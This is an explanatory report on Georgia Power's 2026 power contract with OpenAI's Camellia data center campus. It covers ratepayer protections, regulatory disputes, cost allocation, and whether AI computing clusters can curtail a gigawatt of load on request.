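In December 2025, Georgia Power agreed to file its 2028 rate case so that revenue from large-load customers would provide benefits of at least $556 million a year, according to its *PSC approves savings for customers and energy demands*. For a home using 1,000 kWh a month, that came to $8.50 a month, or $102 a year. The company raised the figures in August 2026, when PSC staff cleared the OpenAI contract.

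| When | Typical home, per month | Typical home, per year | All customers, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | At least $8.50 | $102 | At least $556 million |
| July 2026, when the companies announced the curtailment | Not restated | $102 | Not restated |
| August 2026 | At least $15 | $180 | About $950 million |

Georgia Power announced the 1,000 MW commitment in July and raised its estimate five weeks later, in the joint statement, which does not mention curtailment. In tEDmag's *Georgia Power's 3.2-GW OpenAI Power Deal Approved*, the utility attributed the increase to "projected incremental revenue from new large-load customers," including growth that has yet to happen. OpenAI's payments presumably account for part of the increase, but Georgia Power gave no breakdown by customer.

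The revenue lowers other customers' rates through the rate case, the proceeding in which the PSC decides how much Georgia Power may collect from its customers. The more the PSC expects large-load customers to contribute, the less Georgia Power has to collect from everyone else. In the joint statement, Georgia Power agreed to a minimum forecast of this revenue for each of the three years. The promise is firmer than an ordinary projection because, if data centers pay less than the forecast, the company should have to absorb the difference, at least until its next rate case.

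Households would receive only part of the $950 million. If all 2.8 million Georgia Power customers were typical homes saving $180 a year, the total would be $504 million. The rest must go to customers who use more electricity, such as businesses.

Georgia Power agreed to the $15 only "to the extent" that PSC staff clear enough large-load contracts, including OpenAI's, to cover the capacity certified in December 2025. That condition may be nearly met, given how much of the capacity Southern says customers have claimed. But the joint statement refers to "this and future" contracts, which suggests that clearing OpenAI's contract was not enough to meet it. The agreement also assumes that existing laws and regulations stay in place, and the $15 applies only to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

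### What "downward pressure" means

In the joint statement, Georgia Power promised $15 a month of "downward pressure on rates." Kann and Swartz explain that this means the next base rates will be $15 lower than they would otherwise have been. It does not have to mean a rate cut or a bill credit.

Suppose a household pays $170 a month in 2028, and rising costs would take its bill to $195 in 2029 without the data centers. With $15 of downward pressure, the bill would be $180. Georgia Power would have kept its promise even though the household would be paying $10 a month more than in 2028. The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) points out that storm damage and fuel costs could produce this result.

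OpenAI's July promise that rates "will not go up for residents because of this project" is similar in that rates could still go up for other reasons. Customers cannot check either promise by comparing an old bill with a new one, because neither bill shows what they would have paid without data centers. They will have to rely on the calculations that Georgia Power files and the PSC reviews.

Georgia Power is less careful in its advertising. It tells customers on its website that its growth plan will help "LOWER YOUR BILL" and that large energy users will fund "a discount of ~$180 per year" from 2029. The same page mentions a rate reduction in May 2026 worth about $50 a year to a typical household. The May reduction lowered rates customers were already paying, while the $180 is a reduction from future rates that the PSC has not yet set.

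## The objections of consumer and environmental groups, and the regulators' answer

Critics of the OpenAI contract mainly fear that households and small businesses will end up paying for power plants that Georgia Power builds for Camellia. Because the contract is secret, they can't check whether it prevents that. They have said little about curtailment. The PSC's own staff had enough doubts to threaten an objection in August 2026, which led to the joint statement.

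### The 2025 rules for large customers

In December 2024, Georgia Power asked the Georgia Public Service Commission for new rules covering customers of 100 MW or more, citing unprecedented growth in demand and the risk that large projects would never materialize. The commissioners approved the request unanimously the next month. Their *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company’s Rules and Regulations* added the condition that the utility must use its discretion to keep existing customers "from bearing any of the costs" of serving the new ones.

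The rules allow minimum bills and contracts of 15 years instead of five. The Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) told the press that these terms would help ensure large customers did not leave before paying for the infrastructure that served them.

A large customer that leaves early still owes its minimum bill, though not its normal rates, for the rest of the term. A data center with a minimum bill of $10 million a month would owe $600 million if it left with five years remaining.

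The Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) issued a second order in April 2025, the *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations*. Under it, the PSC can raise a large customer's normal rates later but can't revise the minimum bill in a signed contract. That makes the initial calculation important, but staff had not been able to check it because Georgia Power had given them a framework for setting minimum bills, not a calculation they could replicate. Staff thought the framework was reasonable in concept but reserved judgment until they saw the amounts in real contracts.

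Staff get 30 days to review each contract. If they do not object, the contract counts as approved. If they object, it goes to the five commissioners but still counts as approved unless the commissioners act within another 30 days.

### What the environmental groups asked for

NRDC, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (SACE) wrote to the PSC before the original deadline of 14 August. They asked staff to object and to recommend that commissioners reject the contract unless it fully protected existing customers. The groups praised the 2025 rules as a start but said they left a great deal to Georgia Power's judgment.

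NRDC and its allies relied on 2025 testimony from their expert witness, John Wilson, who described how other customers could lose money even if a data center paid every bill. A contract might end before the plants built to serve it were paid off. If Georgia Power built a $6 billion plant with a 30-year life for a customer with a 25-year contract, about $1 billion of the plant's cost would remain when the contract expired, assuming the company wrote the plant off evenly. Someone else would have to pay the remainder unless the customer renewed or another took its place.

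Wilson also objected to Georgia Power signing these contracts before outsiders see a cost-of-service study, which divides a utility's costs among groups of customers. By the time a rate case exposed a mistake, the contract would already be in force.

The groups proposed specific terms, several of which can be compared with what is public about the OpenAI deal.

| Term | What the groups wanted | What is public about OpenAI's contract |
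|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 20 years | 25 years |
| Minimum payment | Based on at least 80% of the contracted power, and perhaps 90% | A minimum bill applies, but the amount is secret |
| Early exit | Minimum charges for every remaining month | The 2025 rules set the same principle, but the contract's wording is secret |
| Collateral | Cash or irrevocable letters of credit | Unspecified "financial assurances" |
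| Approval | A commission vote above 500 MW or $1 billion of investment | Staff review, with no vote |

The contract meets the first demand but not the last. The amount of collateral may matter most if OpenAI runs into financial trouble. The groups cited a Virginia collateral requirement of $1.5 million per megawatt, with a discount of up to 70% for customers with good credit. For a 3,210 MW campus, that would be about $4.8 billion, or $1.4 billion after the full discount.

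Most of the proposals come from other states' rules, and one passage still refers to Alabama Power. The groups could not read the contract they were criticizing, so they were probably asking for a standard package.

The groups also wanted Georgia Power to publish the main terms of every large-load contract, including "termination, curtailment, and early-exit provisions." "Curtailment" here may mean a customer's right to reduce its contracted load. They did not discuss the 1,000 MW commitment.

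### Who pays for the new plants

Even if OpenAI pays its bills in full, the PSC has to decide how to divide the cost of Georgia Power's plants among classes of customers, such as households and large industry. The utility currently uses a method called 12 coincident peak, or 12 CP. For each month, analysts find the hour when demand on the whole system was highest and measure each class's share of it. They average the twelve monthly shares for each class, and the class pays that percentage of generation costs.

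The method pools the costs of old and new plants. NRDC and its allies warned that it could therefore assign roughly half the cost of generation built for Camellia to residential customers and a further share to small businesses. If the new plants burned gas, the pooled costs might also include an expensive pipeline expansion.

The warning is correct but incomplete, because a new data center also reduces households' share of the cost of existing plants. Suppose households account for 8,000 MW of a 16,000 MW average peak, and existing plants cost $4 billion a year. Households pay half, or $2 billion. A 4,000 MW data center then arrives, and the utility builds plants for it that cost another $2 billion a year. Households now make up 40% of a 20,000 MW peak, so they pay 40% of $6 billion, or $2.4 billion. They pay $800 million toward the new plants but $400 million less for the old ones, so their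 costs rise by $400 million a year.

Household costs rise in this example because each megawatt of new capacity costs twice as much as the old. If the new plants cost the same per megawatt as the old ones, or $1 billion a year, households would still pay $2 billion. So the cost to households depends on how much more per megawatt Georgia Power is paying for new plants than it paid for its existing fleet.

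The minimum bill should close this gap. Under 12 CP, the data center in the example pays 20% of $6 billion, or $1.2 billion, though it caused $2 billion in new costs. With a correctly calculated minimum bill, it would pay the full $2 billion, and the PSC could use the extra $800 million to lower everyone else's rates. The critics therefore care a great deal about the minimum bill calculation, which only Georgia Power and PSC staff can see.

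If the data center cut its use by 1,000 MW in the peak hour of every month, its share of the costs would fall and the household share would rise from 40% to about 42%. Households would still pay less than they would without curtailment if the cuts let the utility avoid building a quarter of the new plants. They would then pay about $2.32 billion, compared with about $2.53 billion if the utility built all the plants anyway. Neither company has said how Georgia Power would count curtailed megawatts when it allocates costs.

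When the PSC considered the 10,000 MW expansion in December 2025, SACE's director, Stephen A. Smith, told GPB (2025), the state's public broadcaster, that the new plants would add at least $20 a month to customers' base rates. He said the figure came from the PSC staff's analysis. Georgia Power was then promising $8.50 a month of downward pressure on rates, which it has since raised to $15. If Smith's figure is right and still applies, even $15 would not cover the increase.

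The Georgia Public Service Commission replied that serving the new customers would not raise rates for existing ones, even if data center growth fell short, because Georgia Power had agreed to backstop the projects financially from 2029 through 2031. But power plants last for decades, so the backstop covers only a small part of their operating life.

### A decision without a vote

The groups also objected to how the PSC made the decision. Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club told commissioners on 13 August that he had read the 100-page contract in about five seconds because the public copy contained only a notice that the full text was redacted. Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal environmental group, pointed out that the location and peak demand were already public, so redacting everything "strains credulity." He asked for a review of at least 60 days, according to The Current GA (2026).

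Georgia Power defends the secrecy on competitive grounds. Commissioners and staff, unlike the public, could read the full contract. Peter Hubbard, one of the two Democrats then on the five-member commission, had read it and still wanted staff to object. He argued that the commissioners should take a position themselves, and the other Democrat, Alicia Johnson, agreed that the decision should not be left to staff. The Republican chairman, Jason Shaw, preferred to wait for staff to finish and "stay out of their way," AJC (2026) reported.

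Hubbard later told The Current GA (2026) that this one contract was far larger than what the commission typically approves in a long-range plan. Those plans go through a contested case, in which outside parties can examine confidential evidence under a nondisclosure agreement and the public can comment, neither of which happens with a large-load contract.

At the same meeting, the PSC's Tom Bond threatened an objection, which according to Kann would have been the first under the 2025 rules. Georgia Power prevented it by extending the review to 26 August.

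Patty Durand, founder of Georgians for Affordable Energy, accused Georgia Power of "disempowering commissioners" by extending the deadline to 26 August, the day before the PSC's energy committee was due to meet. The company said the extension was meant to give staff more time, and it did give them 12 more days to bargain. If staff had objected on the 26th, the commissioners would have had another 30 days to act. Durand was right about the consequence, whatever Georgia Power intended, because staff did not object and the contract took effect before the committee could discuss it.

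### What happens if a data center leaves early

Much of the August dispute was about early exit. Hubbard had said in June that loopholes in the 2025 rules let a company pay for only four years instead of 15. In August, he warned that OpenAI could leave before the contract ended and that someone would have to pay for the infrastructure. He also feared that the AI boom would collapse and leave nobody to bill, The Current reported. Fitz Johnson, a Republican who had helped pass the rules and was running against Hubbard, answered that the rules were among the strongest in the country but that the PSC had to enforce them.

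Hubbard's four-year figure appears to conflict with the April 2025 order, which describes a departing customer as liable for minimum bills through the end of its term. The contracts may contain exceptions that the order does not mention. NRDC and its allies gave a similar figure for Louisiana. They said Meta had sold 80% of its ownership in a data center there on the day it won approval for three gas plants, and that the sale would let Meta leave in as little as four years.

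Under the joint statement, Georgia Power will not ask customers below 100 MW to pay for any "Incremental Cost Revenue Deficiency" if a data center ends its contract early. The Georgia Public Service Commission published the definition of that term.

Georgia Power adds up the forecast cost of serving all its large data centers, including any that have left. It then subtracts the revenue it has received and expects to receive from them over the initial terms of their contracts. This invented example has only two data centers, and A leaves early.

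| | A (leaves early) | B (stays) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast cost | $10 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion |
| Revenue over the initial term | $5 billion | $7 billion | $12 billion |
| Shortfall or surplus | $5 billion shortfall | $1 billion surplus | $4 billion shortfall |

The deficiency starts at $4 billion. Georgia Power subtracts what A owes for leaving, say $2 billion. It then subtracts the value of steps to limit the damage, such as selling A's capacity to someone else or canceling plants it no longer needs. If those steps are worth $1.2 billion, the deficiency falls to $800 million. Finally, it subtracts any other net benefits from the data centers, say $300 million.

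Georgia Power cannot seek the remaining $500 million from households or smaller businesses. The PSC decides whether the company can recover the money at all, and may assign the cost to other large customers. If the PSC refuses recovery, Southern Company's shareholders absorb the loss.

This goes further than the minimum bill alone because it protects smaller customers if a data center's exit payments are too low. It also applies to every data center contract under the 2025 rules, including the six that came before OpenAI's.

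### What the promise leaves open

The formula subtracts termination payments "collected by or owed to" Georgia Power. If A went bankrupt and paid nothing, the company would still subtract the $2 billion that A owed. The deficiency would remain $500 million on paper, but the actual shortfall would be $2.5 billion, and the promise, read literally, would not cover the $2 billion difference. The PSC could read the promise more generously, since Staff and Georgia Power say their agreement is sufficient to protect smaller customers from large-load shortfalls. Strong collateral would also reduce the problem, but the public does not know what OpenAI has provided.

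Combining all data centers creates another weakness. In the example, B's $1 billion surplus goes toward A's shortfall. If A had stayed, the PSC could have used that surplus to lower other customers' rates. Households would lose that benefit even though Georgia Power never charged them for the shortfall.

The formula also uses forecast costs, so if the plants in the example cost $18 billion instead of $16 billion, the extra $2 billion would not count toward the deficiency. The PSC could raise the normal rates of data centers that stayed, but one that left would owe only its fixed minimum bills. The protection therefore depends partly on the accuracy of Georgia Power's construction estimates, and large power projects often exceed their budgets.

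The promise applies only after an early termination, so it gives no protection if a data center completes its contract and then leaves behind plants with years of useful life. The promise also covers only the "initial term," and the companies have not said whether OpenAI's initial term is the full 25 years.

Staff and Georgia Power based their agreement on existing laws and regulations, but a change in the law would not automatically cancel it. If either side thought the change seriously harmed the agreement, it would notify the commissioners, and the two sides would try in good faith to agree on modifications. The commissioners could then keep the agreement or amend it.

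Liz Coyle, executive director of the consumer group Georgia Watch, made a broader version of this criticism. She told Kann and Swartz that the deal appeared to offer ratepayers some benefits, but that these relied on "theoretical assumptions" and that the letter was "full of 'ifs'" that could let costs shift to other customers later. The wording supports her, because although Georgia Power has promised not to seek the deficiency from smaller customers, the commissioners have not committed to rejecting such a charge.

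### Why curtailment is missing from the staff's reasons

The joint statement does not mention curtailment. In it, staff gave only payment terms as their reasons for not objecting: the minimum bills, the new promise on early exits, and the greater downward pressure on rates.

The 2025 rules direct staff to check whether a contract protects existing customers from costs, and the orders name minimum bills, termination and collateral as the terms to examine. They set no test for whether a customer can reduce its power use on request, so staff may have studied the clause and seen no need to discuss it.

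The regulators were also addressing flexibility separately. According to Mondaq, the December 2025 settlement required Georgia Power to report on possible flexibility programs for large customers within 120 days of the PSC's order. The report would have been due around the end of April 2026, well before the OpenAI filing.

However, the staff review is not evidence that the 1,000 MW commitment is reliable or valuable. The payment terms may also depend on that commitment. Georgia Power may have calculated OpenAI's minimum bill assuming that the campus needs generation for its full 3,210 MW, or only for the roughly 2,200 MW it would use during a full curtailment. The lower assumption would make sense if curtailment let the company build fewer plants. But if the campus then failed to cut its use, Georgia Power would need more capacity than OpenAI's minimum bill covered, and other customers might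 have to pay for the extra capacity.

### The response to the agreement

Alicia Johnson, whose district includes Effingham County, demanded more scrutiny of the contract in mid-August but supported it after the joint statement, saying it offered "meaningful protections against shifting the costs and risks" to residential and small-business customers. Shaw credited the staff with some of the strongest residential protections in the nation. Their agreement across party lines carries some weight because commissioners could read the contract.

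Georgia Conservation Voters, a clean energy and consumer group, told The Current GA that the deal "might represent the cutting edge of data center regulation in this country," but said this depended on a majority of commissioners enforcing it in 2028, when the PSC takes up Georgia Power's next rate case and long-range plan. Hubbard called the joint statement a further guarantee but also said that enforcing it would take three votes.

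Other critics saw the new conditions as proof that the original rules had been too weak. Bob Sherrier, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, called the agreement a step in the right direction but said it exposed "big problems with the data center contracts." The staff had cleared six earlier contracts without such a promise, which supports his point, but according to the joint statement, each of those contracts already protected smaller customers.

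SACE's research director, Maggie Shober, said the public still did not know how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centers. According to Winckler, in *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, she also asked what would happen if a campus of this size left or needed less power and the utility could not find a replacement. The joint statement partly addresses the case of a customer that leaves. If a customer stays but uses less power, the protection is the minimum bill, the size of which is secret.

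### The new majority on the commission

On 3 November 2026, two months after the staff cleared the contract, Hubbard defeated Fitz Johnson to win a six-year term on the commission, and Democrat Shelia Edwards beat Republican Josh Tolbert for another seat. With Alicia Johnson, they will give Democrats a 3–2 majority from January 2027, the party's first in decades.

Power bills and data centers dominated the campaign. The Republican-led commission had approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races. Industry supporters put more than $3 million behind Tolbert, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates.

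Hubbard now has the three Democratic votes he spoke of in August if Edwards and Johnson agree with him. He told 95.5 WSB that the commission should make sure data centers are "fully covering their incremental costs" (*New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills*, 2026). He also plans hearings on why power bills are so high. Southern Company's chief executive, Chris Womack, said he was confident the company could address the new commissioners' concerns about affordability, and cited its rate freezes and the benefits of growth (Fortune, *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time*, 2026).

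The new majority won't be able to raise the minimum bill in the OpenAI contract, but it can raise OpenAI's normal rates, decide how to divide the cost of new plants, and rule on any deficiency if a data center leaves. It can also change how Georgia Power calculates minimum bills in future contracts.

No change to the review process had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The 2025 rules call for staff and Georgia Power to discuss changes after the company has filed twelve signed contracts, and OpenAI's was the seventh. The commissioners can act sooner because they kept the authority to issue further orders. They could require a public vote on the next contract of this size, as NRDC and its allies proposed.

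## Whether an AI campus can cut a gigawatt on request

The public documents from the staff's review do not address whether Camellia could physically make the cut OpenAI has promised. A full 1,000 MW cut would be about 31% of the campus's 3,210 MW. In field trials, AI computing clusters have reduced their power use by that percentage for hours, but each cluster drew less than a ten-thousandth of the power Camellia will use.

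OpenAI does not appear to have said how Camellia would cut its power use. Neither Geman nor Newsroom America mentions a method in summarizing the November launch post. The company could use one or more of the following methods.

| Method | Time to act | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing or slowing training | Seconds to minutes | Hours or longer | Delayed training |
| Capping chip power | Seconds | Hours | Slower computing |
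| Moving user requests elsewhere | Minutes | As long as other sites have room | Spare chips at those sites |
| Batteries | Under a second | Minutes for backup units, hours for large installations | Equipment, wear and recharging |
| On-site generators | Minutes | As long as fuel and permits allow | Equipment, fuel and emissions |

### Pausing or slowing training

During training, a model works through huge amounts of data in batches and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, after each one. A training job typically keeps thousands of AI chips near full power for several days to several months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a research review by Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026). Meta used 16,000 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model. Nobody is waiting for the result of any one batch, so an operator can stop the job for a morning and finish it slightly later.

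Checkpoints make this possible. At intervals, the training software saves the weights and everything else it needs to resume, such as its place in the data. To pause a job, the operator saves a checkpoint and stops the chips, then reloads it when power is available again. If the power fails without warning, the job must repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, that would waste an average of half an hour on every chip in the job. A few minutes' notice avoids most of this loss because the software can save a fresh checkpoint before it stops.

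A four-hour pause would delay a 90-day training run by about 0.2%. But a campus already running at full power has no spare capacity to catch up, so finishing the paused job would push back the next one.

Pausing a job also frees less power than the job was using. Mughees and colleagues explain that a facility's power falls only to an idle level of 20% to 25% when its chips stop computing. To free 1,000 MW by pausing alone, OpenAI would have to idle jobs that normally draw about 1,250 to 1,330 MW, or roughly 40% of the campus. It could pause fewer jobs by switching the servers off completely, but shutting them down and restarting them takes longer.

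OpenAI could also slow a training job instead of stopping it. The chips in a large job wait for one another before starting each step, so a few slow chips delay all the rest. The operator therefore has to slow all the chips equally or restart the job from a checkpoint on fewer chips.

### Capping the power of the chips

An operator can leave every job running and limit how much power each chip draws. The chip then lowers its clock speed and voltage. Because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, its power use rises more steeply than its speed. A moderate limit therefore tends to reduce power use by a larger percentage than it reduces computing output.

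Caps take effect within seconds and don't require a checkpoint, which makes them useful when the utility gives little warning. They may cause some wear. Mughees and colleagues cite research linking changes in a chip's speed and voltage to repeated heating and cooling, which can shorten its life. A few dozen cuts a year would probably add little wear, since training chips already swing routinely between high and low power.

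### Work that answers users

Running a finished model is called inference. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, they expect an answer within seconds, so OpenAI can't put the request off until the afternoon. A checkpoint would not help, because the user would still have to wait. Mughees and colleagues describe this kind of live inference as effectively "non-dispatchable," meaning an operator cannot schedule it around the needs of the grid.

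An operator can pause some inference much as it can pause a training job. For example, a company that wants a model to summarize a million documents may only need the results by the next day.

OpenAI could also send live requests to another data center. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested this with two identical Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and the other in Chicago. Each had 80 chips and drew about 60 kilowatts (kW). The researchers reduced the Ashburn cluster's power over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. Software distributed requests according to response times, so it sent more of them to Chicago as Ashburn slowed down.

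About 10% of the traffic moved. In Ashburn, the average wait for an answer to start rose by about 30 milliseconds, too little for most people to notice. Waiting times in Chicago spiked briefly until more chips came into use there. However, the test was small, raising Chicago's power by only 3.1 kW, and the requests came from a benchmarking tool instead of real users.

OpenAI would need chips available elsewhere to move requests away from Camellia. It could keep some idle, which would be expensive, or pause training at another campus to make room for the requests. Either way, the demand would move to another part of the grid, and a storm as wide as Elliott could leave both places short of power at once.

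### Batteries and generators

Batteries and generators would let the campus take less from the grid without reducing its computing. Data centers already have batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which take over instantly when the voltage dips. These batteries are meant to last only until the grid recovers or a backup generator starts, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. Microsoft has used UPS batteries in Ireland to provide grid services since 2022, but such batteries could not support a cut lasting all morning.

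Covering a four-hour cut of 1,000 MW with batteries would require a separate installation able to deliver 4,000 MWh. The batteries would respond in under a second without reducing computing, though each use would wear them slightly. Recharging them over eight hours would add at least 500 MW to the campus's demand, which could be a problem in a cold spell that keeps demand high overnight. OpenAI would also have to keep them charged for emergencies, which would limit their other uses.

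Generators can run for as long as they have fuel. According to Mughees and colleagues, gas engines and simple gas turbines can raise or lower their output by 20 to 60 MW a minute, and more efficient combined-cycle plants by 8 to 20 MW a minute. A campus with ten 100 MW turbines, each adding 20 MW a minute, could go from zero to 1,000 MW in five minutes once the turbines had started. Such plants take one to two years to build.

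Replacing 4,000 MWh with power from gas turbines would release about 2,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, assuming half a ton per megawatt-hour. If Georgia Power called for the cut to avoid running its own turbine, much of this carbon dioxide would replace emissions elsewhere. In a true shortage, the utility's plants would already be running, so the emissions would be additional. In both cases, people living near the campus would be exposed to more pollution.

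### The Phoenix trial

The first major field test of an AI cluster's flexibility used software alone. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which Emerald AI, Oracle, NVIDIA and the utility Salt River Project ran on 256 chips in a commercial data center in Phoenix. Emerald AI's software chose which jobs to pause, which to run on fewer chips and which to cap.

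Salt River Project and a second local utility, Arizona Public Service, required the cluster to cut its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold the cut for three hours and return over another 15 minutes. Afterward, it had to stay below its earlier level so that postponed work did not create a new peak. The software met these requirements on 1 and 3 May 2025, during each utility's peak hours. In a separate test modeled on a 2020 emergency in California, it cut power by 15% and then by another 10%.

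The researchers ran 33 experiments of three to six hours each, with 212 jobs in all. They assigned each job to one of four tiers, which allowed it to lose up to 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its average speed. Every job stayed within its limit.

Capping power across all jobs preserved the most computing overall, while pausing the most flexible jobs affected the fewest jobs. Combining caps and pauses gave the best balance between these two outcomes. Mid-level caps hurt performance more in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, than in fine-tuning or inference.

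These results depended on the jobs the researchers chose. In their four mixes, jobs that could tolerate some slowdown occupied between 56% and 100% of the chips, and many of those jobs could lose half their speed. The software did not slow real-time inference. If most of Camellia's chips were running real-time inference, OpenAI would have far less work to slow down. OpenAI has not said how it will divide the campus's power between training and inference.

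### The London trial

Emerald AI ran a more demanding trial in London in December 2025, on 96 NVIDIA chips in a 130 kW cluster. Over five days, the British grid company National Grid and EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, sent the cluster 22 curtailment requests, some with several minutes' notice and others with none. The software also did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish, whereas in Phoenix the researchers had profiled each job beforehand.

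The 22 calls contained more than 200 separate power targets, which some summaries count as events. Williams and colleagues report that the cluster met every target. In a replay of a 2019 emergency in which lightning led to a sudden loss of generation, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut its power by 40% in about a minute.

The longer tests are more relevant to a freezing morning in Georgia. National Grid and EPRI asked for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours. The software postponed or slowed flexible jobs, while high-priority ones continued at nearly full speed. The cluster also handled several calls within one ten-hour period. A 31% cut for four hours, repeated the next day, is well within the range of these tests.

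Again, most of the work could wait. Williams and colleagues list fine-tuning, training and batch inference among the jobs, but no live service like ChatGPT. The high-priority jobs kept their speed because there were enough lower-priority jobs to slow down.

Emerald AI sells the software used in both trials, and its employees wrote most of both papers. But outside utilities set the Phoenix requirements, and National Grid and EPRI made surprise calls during the London trial, so Emerald AI did not simply choose easy tests. The journal *Nature Energy* has published a version of the Phoenix study.

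### From a small cluster to a gigawatt

The deepest London cut was about 52 kW. Camellia's would be roughly 19,000 times as large.

Colangelo and colleagues found that the number of chips in a job made little difference to how the job responded to a power cap, so a cap that works on one chip should work on thousands of the same model.

The rest of the campus is harder to predict from a small test. Under the assumptions of Mughees and colleagues, cooling and electrical losses account for about 9% to 17% of a facility's energy. Cooling demand falls some time after computing slows. If cooling and losses did not fall at all at first, OpenAI would have to reduce the power of its computing equipment by 34% to 38% to take 1,000 MW off the grid. A cut that size is within the range of the London results but well beyond the 25% cut in Phoenix.

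A larger campus may also have fewer choices about what to pause. The trial clusters ran many small jobs, so the software could spread small slowdowns across them. At Camellia, a single training run might use hundreds of megawatts. Pausing it could produce most of the required cut at once, but each pause would delay one of OpenAI's most valuable projects.

Failures would also matter more at Camellia. If the London software had missed a command, the 50 kW involved would hardly have affected the grid. A control system failure at Camellia could leave Georgia Power 1,000 MW short or make that much load disappear suddenly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that large sites will need to coordinate their computers with their cooling and electrical systems.

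There have been a few steps toward larger tests. *Power Access for AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes work by the data center company Verrus and a federal energy laboratory on a 70 MW testbed. Verrus demonstrated fast curtailment and a smooth switch to operating off the grid. The test involved equipment other than AI chips, so it is better evidence for the electrical side of Camellia's task than for the computing side.

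The Aurora AI Factory, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, should provide a closer comparison. NVIDIA, Emerald AI, EPRI and their partners designed it to be flexible from the start and planned to open it in late 2026. Camellia's full load would still be more than 30 times as large, though.

Google has announced contracts for 1 GW of flexible demand, the same amount as OpenAI, but spread across five utilities. Mughees and colleagues conclude that companies have contracted for flexibility on this scale, or begun bringing it into service, more often than they have tested it in operation. Camellia is still at the contract stage.

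### Why a gigawatt must leave and return gradually

Data centers have dropped more than a gigawatt of load from the grid at once several times, but by accident. The largest such drop in the territory of PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, happened on 22 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced Camellia.

At 7:56 a.m., a wire came loose on a transmission line in Northern Virginia. Protective equipment disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second, as it should, then tried several times to reconnect it. The fault caused voltage disturbances, and nearby data centers switched to backup power. The timeline in the presentation *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that 2,970 MW left the grid first, followed about a minute later by another 1,099 MW. The net reduction was about 3,800 MW.

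Power plants were suddenly producing far more than customers were using. When that happens, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). It reached 60.092 Hz that morning. Voltage also rose because the lines were carrying less power while equipment that supports voltage was still connected. The high voltage then caused the second group of data centers to disconnect from the grid.

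PJM reported no significant effects on reliability. Its operators reduced power plant output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. According to Wharton, the data centers returned within 30 minutes. But the second wave raises a concern about large sites, because one sudden loss of load can cause another.

Engineers estimate how fast the frequency will initially change with a short formula:

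Change in Hz per second = (60 × load lost) ÷ (2 × H × generator capacity)

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds that the energy stored in the generators' spinning parts could supply their full output. In an example grid with about 30 GW of generators and an H of four seconds, suddenly losing 1 GW of demand would initially raise the frequency by 0.25 Hz per second. The rise would become serious within a few seconds unless power plants or other equipment responded.

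Georgia belongs to the much larger Eastern Interconnection, which makes frequency less of a concern. In the July 2026 incident, and in a similar loss of 1,500 MW in July 2024, frequency rose by only about 0.02 to 0.03 Hz for each gigawatt lost. Voltage may be the greater problem because it depends on local conditions. It rose to 7% above normal in 2024, when the lost load was spread across 25 to 30 substations, whereas all of Camellia's load would be in one place.

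A planned cut is safer because the utility can prepare for it. The right speed depends on the emergency. If a large power plant has just failed, a rapid cut helps to replace its output. At Camellia's scale, the 30% cut that took 40 seconds in London would remove about 24 MW every second. On a morning when supply and demand are balanced but tight, a cut that fast could create the imbalance it was meant to prevent. If Camellia took 15 minutes, as the Phoenix cluster did, its demand would fall by about 67 MW a minute, which a few gas turbines could adjust to.

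The campus must also reconnect gradually. In the 2024 incident, many data centers had controls that switched them to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept them there until staff reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours. NERC found no serious problem with the reconnection but warned that one could occur if so much load returned without coordination. It advised grid operators to include ramp rates in their agreements with large customers.

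This advice also applies to paused computing jobs. If Camellia restarted them all at once, demand could jump by 1,000 MW while Georgia Power still had little capacity to spare. Restarting them gradually over an hour would limit the increase to about 17 MW a minute. Several flexible data centers on the same system would also have to stagger their restarts.

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, recommends, but does not require, that grid planners ask data centers for their maximum ramp rates up and down and about any on-site generation they plan to use for demand response. FERC has ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards for such loads by 31 December 2026, but PJM does not expect rules on how data centers must respond to voltage and frequency disturbances until 2027. That would still be before Camellia receives its first power. Neither OpenAI nor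 Georgia Power has published a ramp rate for the campus.

### How much computing OpenAI would lose

The companies have not disclosed how often Georgia Power may call for a cut, so this example is hypothetical. If the utility asked for the full 1,000 MW for four hours on 25 mornings a year, each cut would be 4,000 MWh. The 100 hours of cuts would reduce the campus's annual energy use by about 0.36%, assuming it otherwise ran at full power all year.

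How much computing OpenAI would lose depends on how it cut power. If it paused jobs but left the servers on, it would have to idle about 40% of the campus for those 100 hours. That is equivalent to shutting down the whole campus for 40 hours, or a little under 0.5% of the year. Capping the servers' power would probably lose less computing. If a cap that cut power by 31% slowed the computers by 20%, the loss would be equivalent to a 20-hour shutdown.

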